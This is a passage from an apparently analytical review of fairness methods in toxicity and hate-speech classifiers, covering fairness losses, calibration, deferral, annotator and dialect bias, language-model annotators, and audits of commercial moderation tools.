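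Developers must separately choose how much weight to give fairness. They usually give the ordinary loss a weight of α and the fairness loss a weight of 1 − α, then train a new model for each α they want to consider. Gupta and colleagues instead use a hypernetwork, a second neural network that learns to produce the classifier's weights. As Kovatchev and colleagues describe in the earlier version of the work, the hypernetwork takes in the classifier's weights and both losses, and tests whether a set of weights is optimal. From these tests it learns the whole Pareto front, the set of models for which neither accuracy nor fairness can improve without worsening the other. Developers can then pick a point on the front and extract the matching classifier.

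This roughly halves the computing time. One training run took about 100 minutes, so five values of α would have taken 500. With the hypernetwork, the same five took about 260: 100 for the classifier, 60 for the second network and 20 to extract each version. More importantly, a platform can see every available trade-off before it chooses one. It could also publish the curve to show outsiders how much accuracy or fairness it gave up with its chosen setting.

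Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first concerns fairness to authors and contains 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, offensive or normal. Hateful and offensive tweets counted as toxic. Software classified 9,027 tweets as African American English and 15,756 as Standard American English. The second dataset concerns fairness to the people posts target. It contains 49,782 comments about women and 39,735 about men from Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news articles. The main classifier was BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers froze the layers that turn text into numbers and trained only the final layer, five times for each setting.

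With ordinary training, BERT's accuracy on the tweets was 88.84% overall, 90.35% for standard English and 84.47% for African American English, a difference of 5.88 points between the two groups. With GAP, the difference shrank to 0.09 points and overall accuracy fell to 87.32%. About half of that reduction came from lower accuracy for standard English, which fell by 3.0 points, while accuracy for African American English rose by 2.8 points. On the comments, the difference shrank from 3.88 points to 0.28, and overall accuracy fell from 84.68% to 84.38%.

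The table shows five points along the front for each dataset.

| Weight on accuracy (α) | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap in points | Comments: accuracy | Comments: gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 5.9 | 84.7% | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 88.5% | 4.2 | 84.6% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 2.7 | 84.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 87.7% | 1.2 | 84.5% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 87.3% | 0.1 | 84.4% | 0.3 |

Closing the gap on the tweets lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points, spread evenly over the four steps. On the comments it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, hardly more than the variation between training runs. The last row is a little puzzling, because with a weight of zero on accuracy, nothing in the combined loss rewards correct decisions. Its figures match those of the separate experiment with GAP as a penalty, so the ordinary loss may still have affected training.

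Two older fairness losses left larger accuracy gaps, of 0.95 and 2.36 points on the tweets and 1.82 and 1.26 on the comments. But one was designed to equalise miss rates and the other false-positive rates, while GAP was designed to reduce the accuracy gap, so comparing them on that gap favours GAP. The results don't show that GAP is fairer in general, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim that it is.

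### What equal accuracy can hide

The small loss in accuracy looks less reassuring next to the drop in F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66 on the tweets and from 0.65 to 0.58 on the comments, where accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

Accuracy is also a weak measure here because only about 14% of the selected comments are toxic. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 85.7% accurate, which is higher than both the ordinary model and the fair one. Its accuracy gap between comments about women and comments about men would be only 1.3 points, compared with 3.88 for the ordinary model.

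The imbalance runs the other way in the tweets, and its consequences are more troubling. Annotators marked about 96% of the African American English tweets as toxic, compared with 75% of the standard English ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests biased annotation but take the labels as given. Under these labels, a classifier that flagged every African American English tweet would score above 96% on that group, compared with the 87.26% the model reached with GAP.

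The test set was a tenth of the data, so it held about 900 tweets in African American English, of which only about 30 were labeled acceptable. At 84.47% accuracy, the ordinary model misclassified about 140 of the 900. At most about 30 of those errors could be wrongful flags, so at least about 110 were tweets labeled toxic that the model didn't flag. The easiest way to raise accuracy for this group is therefore to flag more of its tweets. The published results give accuracy for each group but not false-positive rates, so they don't show whether the fairer model did this.

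A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups but have different false-positive and miss rates for each. For example, it could be wrong about 13% of posts in both groups, with all the errors being wrongful removals in one group and missed abuse in the other. A platform that cares about wrongful removals therefore has to measure them directly.

### Not knowing who wrote a post

Platforms rarely know an author's race, religion or sexuality, and public datasets seldom record it. Baldini and colleagues had no information about who wrote the posts they studied, so they grouped posts by whether they mentioned religion, race or gender. This is now common practice. Such experiments can show whether a classifier treats posts about Muslims differently, but not whether it treats Muslim users differently, because a Muslim user's post about football falls into the comparison group.

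Software that infers dialect gives a better indication of who wrote a post, but Gupta and colleagues call dialect a weak stand-in for race and note that the software makes mistakes. Random mistakes make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate for one group of writers and 84% for another. If a fifth of the posts in each inferred group really belong to the other, measured accuracy is 88.8% and 85.2%, so the 6-point gap shrinks to 3.6 points. The mistakes are probably not random. The software is most likely to miss speakers of African American English whose posts look closest to standard English, and a moderation classifier influenced by dialect would also be less likely to flag those posts.

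Separate thresholds need the information for every post a platform judges, while GAP needs it only for the training posts, and the finished classifier uses only the text. A platform could build a training sample from volunteers who state their own identity, which is less intrusive than guessing everyone's. It would still need a second such sample to check the result.

Fairness methods also have to fit people into categories. GAP compares exactly two groups, so the comments experiment used only men and women, and it counted a comment about both once in each group. In the data Baldini and colleagues used, 40% of the test posts that mentioned men also mentioned women. Equal accuracy across two broad groups is little evidence of how accurate a classifier is for people who belong to several smaller ones.

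### Ranking, confidence and deferral

Platforms act on scores, so a fairer classifier also needs scores that remain trustworthy. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested whether fairness training preserves this. The data were 200,000 entries from Civil Comments, about 8% of them toxic, split into 160,000 for training, 20,000 for tuning and 20,000 for testing. Surana trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, in three ways:

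- Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all comments, so rare groups have little influence on the result.
- Reweighting makes comments from rare groups count for more. A group here is an identity combined with a label, such as acceptable comments that mention Jewish people. If there were 20 groups, each comment in a group of 400 would count 20 times. Surana capped the weights at 50.
- Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, shifts weight during training towards whichever groups the model currently handles worst. After each batch it multiplies a group's weight by exp(0.001 × the group's loss). If one group's loss stayed at 2 and another's at 0.1, their relative weight would change almost sevenfold over 1,000 batches.

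Two variants of AUC show which way a classifier errs on comments that mention an identity. BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") is the chance that a toxic comment with no identity mention scores above an acceptable comment that mentions the identity. A low value means the model gives harmless comments about the group high toxicity scores, which leads to over-moderation. BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") is the chance that a toxic comment mentioning the identity scores above an acceptable comment that mentions none. A low value leads to under-moderation of abuse involving the group.

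| Identity mentioned | Test comments | BPSN, ordinary | BPSN, reweighted | BNSP, ordinary | BNSP, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.948 | 0.830 |
| Black | 146 | 0.764 | 0.822 | – | – |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 | 0.910 | – | – |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.801 | 0.917 | – | – |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.850 | 0.928 | – | – |
| Christian | 474 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.951 | 0.831 |
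| Female | 566 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Male | 506 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.857 |

Under ordinary training, an acceptable comment mentioning white people outranked a toxic background comment in 22% of pairs. Reweighting cut this to about 12%, but the share of pairs in which a toxic comment mentioning white people ranked below an acceptable background comment rose from 5% to 17%. Group DRO had the same effect, usually with smaller gains and losses. The AUC within each identity group hardly changed. The model had lowered its scores for both harmless and toxic comments that mention an identity, without getting better at telling them apart.

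The dashes mark groups with fewer than 50 toxic test comments, too few for a stable BNSP. These include Black, Muslim, Jewish, and gay and lesbian people. The experiment shows that reweighting made the classifier less likely to mistake harmless comments about them for toxic ones, but not how much protection from abuse they lost in exchange.

#### Calibration and confident errors

Surana measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts comments into 15 bins by score and averages the difference between each bin's mean score and the share of its comments that are toxic. Ordinary training gave an error of 0.013 overall, but 0.087 for comments mentioning white people and 0.144 for those mentioning Jewish people. A platform that checked calibration only across all comments would miss these larger errors.

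Part of that difference comes from sample size. If a bin holds five comments that all score 0.5, the toxic share can be 40% or 60% but never 50%, so the error is at least 0.1 even when the scores are perfect. Such errors add up when 83 comments are spread over 15 bins, but almost vanish for the 18,217 background comments. Comparisons between training methods on the same group are more reliable. For comments mentioning white people, reweighting tripled the excess error over the background, from 0.077 to 0.232. Group DRO removed the excess by making calibration bad everywhere, with an error of 0.118 even on background comments.

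Fairness training also created a new kind of mistake by giving some acceptable comments scores above 0.99. Under ordinary training, no acceptable comments in the three groups Surana examined (those mentioning white people, Muslims, or gay and lesbian people) scored that high. After reweighting, between 2.5% and 4.3% did, and after Group DRO, between 1.5% and 3.3% did. Reweighting lowered the scores of most harmless comments but raised a few to near certainty. "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" went from 0.68 to 0.99. A platform that automatically removes posts above 0.8 and sends less certain ones to reviewers would have sent this comment to a reviewer under ordinary training but removed it under either fairness method.

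These percentages are based on very few comments. For the 129 comments mentioning gay or lesbian people, 4.3% is at most five comments. The same shift appeared in all three groups and with both methods, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

#### Why later corrections did not help

Platforms can try to correct a model's scores after training. One method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, which spreads all scores out or pulls them together. It made no difference to any of the three models. Dividing by a single number can't correct errors concentrated in a few groups or shift every score downward, which seems necessary to correct Group DRO's inflated scores. Group DRO still ranked well, with an overall AUC of 0.928 against 0.940 for ordinary training, so a correction that also shifted the scores might have worked better.

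Surana also searched for a separate threshold for each identity, an approach similar to that of Hardt and colleagues. On the ordinary model, the error rate for comments mentioning white people was 19.9 points above the background rate, and the best threshold reduced the gap only to 19.7 points. For comments mentioning Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points. Surana attributes these results to harmless comments with extreme scores, which no threshold can separate from toxic ones. But the ordinary model produced very few extreme scores, so this explanation fits the reweighted model better. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary model ranks comments mentioning these groups poorly. Its AUC among comments mentioning white people was 0.763, so moving the threshold mostly exchanges wrongful flags for misses. A threshold tuned on a few hundred comments may also fail on the next few hundred,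 which would explain why results worsened for comments mentioning Muslims.

Deferral, which Surana calls abstention, sends the comments with scores nearest 0.5 to a person. With ordinary training, deferring a tenth of the comments cut the overall error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 2.41%, and deferring three tenths cut it to 0.75%. Comments mentioning white people improved much less, and their error rate was still 11.4 points above the background when the model deferred three tenths. The remaining errors are on comments with scores further from 0.5. Some are probably toxic comments with scores near zero, since few acceptable ones scored above 0.9.

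Deferral helped some identity groups more than others. With 20% of comments deferred, the excess error was about one point or less for comments mentioning Muslims, women or men. Surana's broad conclusion that deferral helps identity-related content least therefore depends heavily on one group. With Group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as the model deferred more, because its confidence no longer indicated whether it was right. This is a more serious problem for a platform that relies on human review. Even the successful version has a practical limit, because no large platform can have people read 30% of its posts.

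Surana considers reweighting the more defensible of the two fairness methods. The new confident errors are a strong reason for hesitation on a platform that automatically removes high-scoring posts. The test may also have been unfair to Group DRO, because background comments still held 83% of the group weight after Surana slowed the adjustments to keep training stable. The models may also perform poorly on other data. On HateXplain, a set of social media posts, the ordinary model's AUC dropped to 0.564, little better than guessing. But that test counted merely offensive posts as acceptable, so a model trained to detect toxicity was bound to look worse.

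### How both can improve at once

Some experiments report gains in both fairness and accuracy. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, built a moderator from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model. When the moderator's assessment of a post is uncertain, a second copy of the model assesses the post using Wikipedia articles about the group it targets. For a post praising "how things were in the South before", those articles would supply the history of slavery and segregation. The moderator then combines both assessments into a verdict.

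The test used 600 short texts from ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of subtle hate speech, with 100 for each of six target groups. The system's average recall was 75%, compared with 59% when the same model simply reasoned step by step before answering. The false-positive rate also fell, from 4.5% to 3.1%.

Gajewska and colleagues measure fairness by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of acceptable posts left alone. This corrects for an imbalance between hateful and acceptable posts but doesn't compare groups, so a system could score well on average and still fail one group badly. Their results by group do support a claim of fairness in the ordinary sense, because recall varied less across the six groups with consultation (68% to 80%) than with step-by-step reasoning (46% to 82%). If about half of each sample was hateful, as in the full dataset, each of these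 figures could be off by about 12 points either way.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the consultation. Without it, the moderator caught none of the hateful posts about LGBTQ people, while the same model with the simplest prompt caught 43%. The moderator seems designed to rely on advice, so its performance alone is a poor baseline. The system is also given the target group as an input. The "community" is a language model with access to an encyclopedia, and nobody from the six groups took part in the decisions.

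These results are consistent with the trade-offs that Gupta and colleagues found, because a Pareto front describes only the best that a given model can do with given data. Suppose one model could reach 88% accuracy with a 4-point gap between groups, or 87% with a 1-point gap. If careless training left it at 85% with a 6-point gap, better training could improve both numbers. Once the model reaches the front, narrowing the gap further lowers accuracy. But the front can move. The background articles move it by helping the model correctly classify posts it would otherwise misjudge, and more data or retraining the layers that Gupta and colleagues kept frozen can move it too. The impossibility results still apply to the improved model.

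Outside moderation, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) found negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in public policy problems, such as choosing whom to help when resources are limited. Menon and Williamson's formula may partly explain this, since swapping people whose scores are close to the cutoff barely reduces accuracy. Moderation may also have many borderline posts. But a platform can't protect harmless posts that score 0.99 by making small changes near the cutoff, because their scores are too far from it.

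### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers may also find a fairer model without giving up accuracy, because many different models are equally accurate. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) retrained one public toxicity classifier 40 times and another 20 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They kept the 35 versions of the first and 18 of the second whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the published model.

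For 34% of posts in four collections of difficult examples, at least two of the 35 versions of the first classifier gave conflicting verdicts. The figure for the 18 versions of the other classifier was 24%. These percentages rise with the number of versions compared, since each added version is another chance for a conflict. Two random versions disagreed on 8.4% of posts for the first classifier and 6.9% for the second, which is a better estimate of how many verdicts would change if a platform retrained its model once. The rates would also be lower on ordinary posts, most of which are clearly acceptable.

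The versions disagreed more on some subjects than others. In one comparison, they disagreed on 38% of statements about race and 20% of hostile statements about women or men. They disagreed more often on posts that had divided human annotators, but they also often disagreed on posts that every annotator had judged the same way, so ambiguity in the posts explains only part of the disagreement.

Gomez and colleagues compare the classifier to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that this violates procedural fairness even when the verdict is correct, because no rule accounts for it. But by their figures, a typical contested post would split the 35 versions about 30 to 5, which is far from an even coin flip, so a majority vote would settle most cases fairly firmly. A deployed model also normally applies the same boundary to everyone who posts, although where that boundary lies is arbitrary. Someone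 whose post comes down because of it can't find out, since the notice would cite the same rule in either case, and inspecting the model wouldn't reveal that an equally good one would have left the post up. Only the platform can discover this, by training several versions and comparing them. It could then send the contested posts to human reviewers.

The same disagreement weakens the common defence that making a classifier fairer would make it less accurate. If 35 versions are equally accurate but make different mistakes, a platform can keep the same accuracy and choose the version whose mistakes fall most evenly across groups. A company that trains only one version therefore can't claim that its disparity was unavoidable. Baldini and colleagues found that fairness can vary even more than accuracy from one seed to the next, so the versions may differ considerably in fairness.

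Choosing well between versions of a classifier requires more data than most of these experiments had. With only 83 comments about a group, a version can look fairest because of luck on a few verdicts, so a platform would have to confirm the choice on new posts. Chance in training also affects the results. Gupta and colleagues averaged five runs, but Surana's confidence intervals come from resampling the test comments, so they don't show how much the results would change if the model were trained with another random seed.

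## Who labels the data, and how that shapes measured accuracy

The accuracy figures in these experiments measure agreement with annotators' labels, including the mistaken ones. Random mistakes make every comparison a little noisier. But if annotators wrongly flag mostly one group's posts, developers end up training classifiers to over-flag that group, and the over-flagging raises test scores because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

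### Dialect in the training data

The best-documented case is African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. "I saw his ass yesterday" can sound hostile to an outsider, but to a speaker of the dialect it means "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. One was the set of 24,783 tweets on which Gupta and colleagues later tested Group Accuracy Parity. In that set, the more strongly software associated a tweet with African American English, the more likely annotators were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). In the other collection, of about 100,000 tweets, the correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.35.

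Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The classifier trained on the smaller set flagged as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%) because annotators had labelled nearly all the tweets in that dialect offensive.

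In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar pattern across five datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each and ran it on tweets by users whose language resembled that of Black or white neighbourhoods. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifier put Black-aligned tweets in a negative category 1.1 to 2.7 times as often as white-aligned tweets.

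Some of that gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote, so Davidson and colleagues repeated the test on tweets that contained the same keyword. Most gaps shrank but persisted, and a few reversed. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, one classifier labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out real differences without reliable labels for the tweets they tested.

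The way researchers collect posts also skews the data. Several of the datasets began with a search for terms from lists of slurs, and some of those terms are common in African American English. The search therefore returned too many tweets in that dialect, particularly those most likely to look offensive, which better annotators could not have fixed.

To isolate the annotators' role, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of workers. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat this as a clue to the author's race. The third was asked to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

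| What workers considered | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same, so the labels depended on what annotators knew about the author. The experiment doesn't prove the lower figures are correct. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The question's wording mattered even more than the added information, since far more annotators thought a tweet could offend someone than were offended themselves.

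### What annotators believe

Annotators also differ in their attitudes. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, and another 173 to rate larger shares of 571 posts. Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). People who highly valued the freedom to say offensive things also rated these posts as less racist (−0.47), while people who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Whether such a post gets labeled "abusive" can therefore depend on who reviews it.

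For posts in African American English, the associations were much weaker. In the study with 641 people, the correlation between racist beliefs and rating the posts as racist was 0.09, and no measured belief predicted how offensive people found them. In the other study, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist. Neither study found a difference between Black and white annotators on these posts, though the larger study could have missed a small one because its participants were 13% Black and rated five posts in the dialect. Still, hiring more Black annotators without changing anything else might not reduce a platform's dialect bias much.

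Both studies asked for personal impressions. Annotators who have to apply a detailed policy would probably differ less.

### How a fairer classifier can score worse

Biased labels affect measured fairness as well as measured accuracy. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 posts in African American English and 1,000 in standard English, 100 posts in each group actually break the rule. Annotators correctly label all 200 violations, but they also mislabel 80 acceptable posts in African American English as violations.

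In each half, two classifiers each catch 80 of the 100 real violations and wrongly flag 9 clearly acceptable posts. They differ only on the 80 posts the annotators misread. The ordinary classifier has learned the annotators' habit and flags 60 of those posts, while the fairer one flags 10.

| | Ordinary classifier | Fairer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, biased labels | 96.1% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy, corrected labels | 94.1% | 96.6% |
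| False-positive rate in the dialect, biased labels | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| False-positive rate in the dialect, corrected labels | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Recall in the dialect, biased labels | 78% | 50% |
| Recall in the dialect, corrected labels | 80% | 80% |

On the biased labels, the fairer classifier appears to lose 2.5 points of accuracy. On the corrected labels, it gains 2.5 points.

For standard English, both classifiers have a false-positive rate of 1.0% and recall of 80%. Measured against the biased labels, the ordinary classifier has nearly the same error rates in both dialects, so it comes close to equalized odds, while the fairer one appears to miss half the abuse in African American English. A developer who enforced equalized odds on these labels would choose the ordinary classifier, which wrongly removes 69 posts in African American English, over the fairer one, which wrongly removes 19.

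Gupta and colleagues lost accuracy when they closed the gap on tweets. The labels may likewise account for some of that loss, but nobody can say how much without relabelling the tweets.

If the annotators in the example had been right about the 80 posts, the ordinary classifier really would be better. A company therefore needs independent evidence that its labels are wrong before it dismisses a drop in measured accuracy.

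### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use large language models to label the data, which is much cheaper than paying people. Recent studies suggest that the models' labels show some of the same patterns as human labels.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the most direct test of dialect. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration, each in both standard English and African American English with the same content, and asked 19 models whether each one was toxic. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. With only 20 pairs, the gap for any single model is uncertain. The agreement in direction is stronger evidence, although models trained on similar text do not provide 18 independent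 results.

The same study also put names associated with different ethnic groups into otherwise identical texts. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as more aggressive, but the average difference was only about one percentage point. Dialect had much larger effects than names on most qualities tested with both. Törnberg suggests developers may have concentrated on correcting the most noticeable biases, such as lower hiring scores for people with Black-associated names.

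Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, looked at how readily newer models see hate. They gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, a ten-question survey about social media comments that human annotators had already rated. Their statistical model separates the comment from the person or machine rating it. For any two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", it assumes that:

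log(odds of the more hateful answer) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's threshold − height of that step

A rater with a low threshold is more likely to rate a given comment as hateful. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds (correlation 0.52), so over-flagging may diminish as models improve.

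Thresholds also varied with the group a comment targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant shift. For comments targeting Muslims, all nine models had a lower threshold for labeling a comment hateful than they did in general, and for comments targeting gay people, most had a higher one. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable models had lower ones. A platform that moved to a stronger model might therefore wrongly flag fewer posts but also miss more attacks on some groups. The scale comes from human ratings, so part of each shift could reflect a bias in those ratings that the models don't have.

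*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) also found a tendency to over-flag. GPT-5-mini's labels matched human labels on 86.4% of 7,838 texts. The model labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled acceptable, and 270 texts acceptable that people had labelled hateful. The imbalance depends partly on how many of the texts people had labelled acceptable.

Even so, model labels can be more useful than crowd labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to find hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, using either 3,800 labels from crowdworkers, which cost $316, or about 25,000 from GPT-5.2, which cost $28. The GPT-5.2 labels produced the better classifier on three of the four base models, measured against human majority votes.

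The models labelled comments about border control hostile much more often than humans did. The gap was 49 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and similar for every other model set-up tested. These comments made up too little of the data to affect the overall scores, but people who criticise border policy would notice the over-flagging. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With GPT-5.2 labels, between 11% and 30% of errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels, so fewer errors would reach human reviewers.

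Developers usually check a model annotator by comparing a sample of its labels with human ones. Törnberg warns that this comparison is unlikely to reveal the biases in the study. If the people and the model misread a dialect in the same way, the check counts the shared mistake as agreement.

### Four ways to handle disagreement

Majority vote is the usual way to settle disagreements between annotators, but it overrules dissent whether it comes from carelessness or from knowledge that most annotators lack. If five annotators each make independent mistakes on 20% of posts, the majority is wrong on only about 6%. But if 20% of annotators understand a dialect and the rest misread it, a random panel of five will choose the correct label only about 6% of the time.

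Platforms can instead rely on experts or members of the affected group. Benchmarks written by native speakers do the same for other languages. The approach makes most sense where the usual annotators lack information, as with dialect, but expertise in one subject may not carry over to another. Feminist and anti-racism activists provided labels for one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested, and the classifier trained on it still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

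A simulated community is a weaker substitute for a real one. Gajewska and colleagues tested a system that consults a language model supplied with Wikipedia articles about the targeted group, and they scored it against labels from crowdworkers. If the language model had correctly identified something the crowdworkers missed, the test would have counted it as an error.

Another approach is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. A model predicts how each annotator would label a post, the platform chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system combines the predicted votes of annotators who fit that make-up. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of white annotators and 30% of Black annotators would call a post offensive. If the jury is three quarters white and one quarter Black, the expected share of offensive votes is 52.5%, a majority, and the post comes down. If the jury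 is evenly split, the share is 45% and the post stays up.

This approach lets a platform publish and defend the make-up of its juries, a choice that is otherwise hidden. But it requires many labels from each annotator, as well as personal information about them. The jury must also be defined by relevant traits. Sap and colleagues found that beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts far better than race did, but a platform would have trouble justifying a quota for people with racist beliefs. The jurors' ratings are also predicted, so a post may be judged without anyone from the group having read it.

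Researchers can also use uncertainty to look for groups whose judgements a model represents poorly. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on two hate-speech datasets that record annotators' gender and ethnicity. For each annotation, they compared how far the model's probability was from that annotator's label and from the majority label. For example, if a model gives a post a 0.7 probability of being hateful, one annotator labels it "hateful" and the majority label is "acceptable", the squared error is 0.09 against the annotator's label and 0.49 against the majority label. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.40, so the model is closer to the dissenter. They then measured how much each group's pattern of differences departed from the overall pattern.

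They conclude that the method uncovers hidden bias against non-white people that accuracy-style scores miss. The evidence is mixed. In one dataset, the patterns for non-white annotators usually differed most from the overall pattern. In the other, the pattern for non-white men differed least for 10 of the 11 models.

The measure is also limited because the difference is zero whenever an annotator agrees with the majority, whatever the model predicts. In the first dataset, about 95% of labels agreed with the majority. A group can therefore stand out because its members dissent more often, or because it is small and contributes little to the overall pattern. The method may help find posts worth reviewing again, but it doesn't show whose label is right or whether the model is unfair.

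### When people disagree about values

All of these methods work best when there is a mistake to find, but two people can understand a post perfectly and still disagree about whether it should stay up. The link between ratings of anti-Black posts and views on free speech suggests that some annotators disagree in this way. Neither more information about a post's author nor more annotators will remove that disagreement. The "corrected labels" in the worked example make sense only if each post has a right answer, and some posts may not have one.

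A platform may be able to apply a rule consistently without settling the moral question. It can state the rule and ask annotators whether a post breaks it, whatever they think of the rule. The German study by Hakimi and colleagues gives some support to this. When annotators answered a single broad question about hostility to immigrants, their agreement was only 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 when annotators instead decided first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively in one of several listed ways. The two versions used different samples and slightly different statistics, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

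Asking the two questions also helped GPT-5.2. With the broad question, it labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile. With the two questions, it labelled 34% that way, almost the same as the human rate.

Considerable disagreement remained, mostly over whether a portrayal was negative. An expert who relabelled 120 comments matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them. If careful people applying the same written rule differ on about one comment in eight, a fairness method that lowers measured accuracy by one or two points may not make the classifier meaningfully worse.

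A clear rule can also have unequal effects. The German definition counts blaming immigrants for social or economic problems as a negative portrayal, so it covers a comment that blames them for rising rents. Some readers would call that comment hostile, and others would call it political opinion. A rule against profanity would fall more heavily on communities that swear affectionately, even if every annotator applied it perfectly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that moderation systems rely too much on how a message looks and too little on what it does. They point out that the best-documented dialect penalty occurs in English, the language with the most training data, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. On their account, a platform would have to change what it asks annotators to look for, because collecting more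 labels under the same definition would reproduce the penalty.

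## Audits of moderation tools across identity groups

In the training experiments, researchers built and tested their own models. Many websites instead use a finished tool from a technology company, which rarely shows outsiders its training data or weights. But several companies offer their classifiers through an API, which lets other software send in a text and get back a score. Outsiders can therefore run a black-box audit, in which they choose the texts and study the scores without seeing how the tool produces them.

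### Three ways to test a closed tool

An auditor can run a moderation tool on posts that people have already labelled and compare its error rates across identity groups. The result depends on the labels and on whether the posts about each group are equally hard to judge. Suppose the acceptable posts about Muslims in the test set mostly discuss terrorism, while those about Christians mostly discuss Christmas. A higher false-positive rate for the posts about Muslims would be weak evidence that the tool reacts to the word "Muslim".

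Counterfactual term swaps change only the name of the group in a sentence, so a difference in scores can be traced to that name. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services this way. "Being Muslim is fun" got an average score of 0.42, and "Being Christian is fun" got 0.36. A gap like this changes the moderation decision only when the threshold falls between the two scores. The method also requires that both versions of a sentence deserve the same decision, which may not hold when a swap changes more of the meaning than the group's name. For example, one post in the study's data complained about the Muslim world ripping off Christians, and the swapped version had Christians ripping off Christians.

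The two sentences in a contrasting pair share most of their words but differ in meaning, so the correct verdict differs too. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a whole test suite, *HateCheck*, this way. They chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the 29 tests contain different kinds of hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain acceptable sentences that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

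The researchers made most of the sentences from templates, filling a blank with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped that sentence and all others made from the same template. This left 3,728 test cases.

HateCheck ran its suite of hate speech detection tests on two BERT models and two commercial tools, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows each system's accuracy on six of the tests.

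| Test | Correct verdict | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]" | Hateful | 89% | 91% | 99% | 8% |
| Slur used as an insult | Hateful | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group | Acceptable | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Acceptable | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
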